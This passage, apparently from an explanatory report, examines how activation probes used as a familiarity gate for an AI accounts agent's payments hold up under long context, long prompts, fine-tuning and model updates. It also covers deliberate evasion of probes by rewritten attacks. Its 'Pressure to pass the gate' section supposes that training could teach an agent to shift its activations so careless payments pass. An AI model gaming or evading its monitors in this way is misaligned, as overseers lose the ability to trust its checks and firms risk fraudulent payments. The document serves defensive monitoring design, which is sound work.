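Most experiments on familiarity use a single short question, but a payment call comes after a long history of emails and ledger entries. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes for known facts on plain statements, then tested how well they work when other text comes first. The table gives the probes' average accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, where guessing would give about 51%.

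| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 82.0% |
| Quotation marks around the name | 79.7–80.2% |
| An unrelated sentence first | 79.1% |
| The same fact asked as a question first | 75.6% |
| Facts about other subjects first | 75.3% |
| Facts about the same subject first | 65.0% |

The accounts agent will usually have read several facts about Brennick Castings before it pays an invoice, and the probes did worst in that condition. The AUROC fell less sharply there, from 0.896 to 0.771, so part of the loss comes from the threshold. A developer could recover that part by calibrating the threshold on prompts like the agent's.

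A long conversation can even reverse what a direction seems to mean. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. Half the point of a truth probe is lost if it only detects which answer the model is about to give, so they also trained it on prompts where the user had declared "opposite day" and the expected answers were wrong. They then replayed role-play conversations and calculated, over a set of questions:

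margin = Σ (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

The margin stayed positive throughout for basic science questions, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so the probe scored false answers as truer than true ones. This happened in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, where the right answers are open to dispute, but also in one where the assistant ends up calling itself a god. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

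These conversations are far stranger than an email thread about an invoice, and the probe measured truth rather than familiarity. But the changes affected only the subject under discussion, so a developer who tests a probe with general questions midway through a run could miss them. Steering also had different effects at different points in a conversation, so the result of a causal check on a short prompt may not hold later in a conversation.

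Prompt length causes a separate problem for probes that combine scores from many tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code with a harmful request placed somewhere in it.

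| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt fails because the harmless text dilutes the signal. If 50 tokens score 8 and the other 899,950 score −1, the average is −0.9995, almost the same as for harmless code, but the highest window still scores 8. Using the highest single tokens instead risks false alarms, because many tokens in a long prompt might score high by chance. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. These results informed the probes that Google now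 uses in Gemini, so activation monitoring can work at scale if developers test it on prompts as long as those it will be used on.

A familiarity gate that reads only the token "Castings" avoids the dilution, but earlier text can still influence its score. To prevent this, the software could take the payee's name from the payment call and run it through the model separately, in a short fixed prompt. The developer could calibrate the score on that prompt, and a forged email could affect the score only through the name. The score would ignore what the ledger contains about the supplier, but the software can check the ledger directly. None of the experiments here tests this proposal.

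### Other languages

There is little evidence on language differences. The small, single-author forum experiment on Gemma 2 2B described earlier also tested Arabic. In English, basketball became the top guess for Michael Batkin when the author doubled the strength of Jordan's features. At five times their normal strength, the probability of basketball fell to 1.6%.

The Arabic test measured the probability of the word for "ball", which begins the names of several sports. Adding Jordan's features at their normal strength raised it from 18.7% to 28.0%, but adding them at twice that strength lowered it to 5.2%. In this example, therefore, the features could be boosted more in English than in Arabic before the effect broke down. In the Eiffel Tower example, however, the doubled boost also worked in Arabic, although it pushed the model towards its wrong answer, Dubai. A handful of names can't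 establish a general difference between the languages, and these tests didn't measure how well a probe detects unfamiliar names.

A more useful test for a gate would score the same companies in each language and script on the firm's invoices and report a false alarm rate for each. A firm with suppliers in Cairo may need Arabic names in its calibration data, just as the novelty score described earlier needed Swahili examples in its reference set.

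### Training on new facts and updating the model

A firm might fine-tune the model on its suppliers to make them familiar to it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that this kind of training can make a model worse at recalling what it already knows. They invented 3,000 people, each with birth and death years, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it to answer questions.

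One version of the model practised only on people it had already learned about. In other versions, all the practice questions about one attribute, such as subject of study, were about the 1,000 people the model had never seen. When tested on people they had learned about, these versions got less than half as many questions about that attribute right as the first version did. They were also less accurate on questions about real people and places. A small amount of wholly new material did more harm when the practice questions included no familiar examples of the same attribute.

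The model's attention to the person's name when it began its answer fell along with its accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues had found that steering towards "unknown name" also reduces attention to names, so the two effects may be related, but Dang and colleagues did not measure a familiarity signal. To test whether the change in attention causes the mistakes, they added a training penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values. This prevented much of the drop in accuracy. But on the questions about real people and places, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

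The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that shared most of their words with the training questions but had a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions that had the same meaning in different words.

Dang and colleagues reduced the problem by ending the training with facts the model already knew. When these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. The researchers ran most of these experiments on the 1.5-billion-weight model and repeated the main ones on models with up to 32 billion weights. For the accounts agent, the simpler solution is to leave supplier details in the ledger, where a clerk can also correct them.

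Any fine-tuning can make an existing probe unreliable, even if it teaches the model no new facts. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, froze them, and tested them again after 12 kinds of update. The updates were either quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or LoRA fine-tuning, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights.

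| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes left below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 21% for high-stakes requests and 8% for refusals. Duan did not test a familiarity probe. The 2,520 cases also provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would, because they mostly come from the same few updates to two models, measured at six layers with five versions of each probe. Even so, the difference between the effects of quantization and fine-tuning is too large to dismiss.

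Fine-tuning had usually moved the signal without destroying it. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that approximately converts each new activation x back to the old one. The developer then applies the frozen probe h to Ax instead of x. In a test of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 in which the probe had gone stale.

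A familiarity probe needs extra care here, because an update can change what the model knows. If fine-tuning has taught the model about Brennick Castings, the probe's score for that name should change. A map fitted on prompts about Brennick might undo that change and make the supplier look unknown again. Fitting the map on names that the update did not cover would be safer.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid depending on the exact directions in the first place. They describe each activation x by its angle to the activations aᵢ of several hundred fixed examples:

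angleᵢ = arccos(x · aᵢ / (|x| |aᵢ|))

If an update rotates all the activations together, the dot product x · w between an activation x and a fixed probe direction w changes, but the angles between activations stay the same. Probes trained on these angles held up better than ordinary probes after updates. They could also work on a different model without new labels, keeping on average at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the AUROC fell from 0.891 on the original model to 0.725 on others. A developer would therefore still have to retest the probe after changing models.

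### Pressure to pass the gate

The failures described so far are unintentional. A fraudster, however, benefits from a wrong score and controls the company name, the invoice and the emails. Text written to seem familiar could lower the score without making the payment any safer.

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors against deliberate evasion. The probe they selected missed 9% of plainly worded attacks but 42% of those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 9% of the plain attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The best protection for a payment gate is probably evidence from a source the sender can't write to, such as the firm's own payment history.

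Training can create similar pressure. Suppose a developer rewards the accounts agent for completed payments and penalises it for each alarm. The agent may learn to check suppliers more carefully, but training could also change its activations so that the same careless payments score as familiar. Either change would lower the alarm rate. None of the studies here tests this for a familiarity signal, but Obeso and colleagues used adapters to change a model's activations and make a probe more accurate, so training could presumably also make a probe less accurate.

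Selection has the same effect, but milder. A developer who tries ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms may have picked the version whose activations the probe reads least accurately. To avoid this, the developer should leave the alarms out of the training reward and the choice between versions, and judge the gate by how many planted faulty payments it catches.

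### A specification that a developer can test

The table lists six requirements for a familiarity gate. Some evidence supports each one, but the combination is an untested proposal.

| Requirement | Test | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real obscure names as controls | The score separates them from famous names better than spelling and length do | Tested with questions in small models, not with payment calls |
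| Held-out task families | Detection stays acceptable on a kind of task left out of training, such as refunds | Tested for harmful requests, proposed for familiarity |
| Causal checks | Teaching the model about a name changes its score | Partly tested in small models |
| Recalibration after each update | Detection and false alarm rates pass again before the new model is used | Repair tested on other probes, proposed for familiarity |
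| Several independent signals | They rarely miss the same faulty payments | Combinations tested, independence often doubtful |
| Fixed limits on irreversible tools | No score can release an action that breaks a limit | Simple rules tested separately, proposed here as part of the gate |

To test whether learning about a name causes its score to change, a developer could invent 200 suppliers and train the model on a random half. The two halves should have similar scores before training and different scores afterwards. Because the split is random, spelling, length and language can't explain the difference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with invented aliases came close to this test, and learned and unlearned names could be told apart from the model's activations. Steering the activations tests only whether the model itself uses the signal, which a gate doesn't require.

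Oldfield and colleagues used another check that would be easy to copy. They either added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and trained a monitor to detect which. The text contained no clue, so when the monitor succeeded with strong enough vectors, it showed that a monitor can read the activations. It may still rely on the text in its real task.

How much a second signal adds depends on how independent its mistakes are from the first's. If two monitors each miss 20% of faulty payments, together they miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated and 20% if they always fail on the same payments. A second monitor also adds false alarms, as repeated checks do. The developer has to count joint misses on known faulty payments, because they can't be calculated from the monitors' separate AUROCs.

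Kramár and colleagues combined signals more cheaply by using a probe for the clear cases and sending the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Both monitors still depended on the user's text. A lookup in a ledger that the accounts agent can't edit is likely to be more independent.

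The fixed limits should apply whatever the score. The payment software might cap transfers to first-time payees at £20,000 a day in total, require a clerk's approval for anything above that, and block payments for two days after a change of bank details. Even if every probe failed at once, the agent could send new payees no more than £20,000 a day without a clerk's approval.
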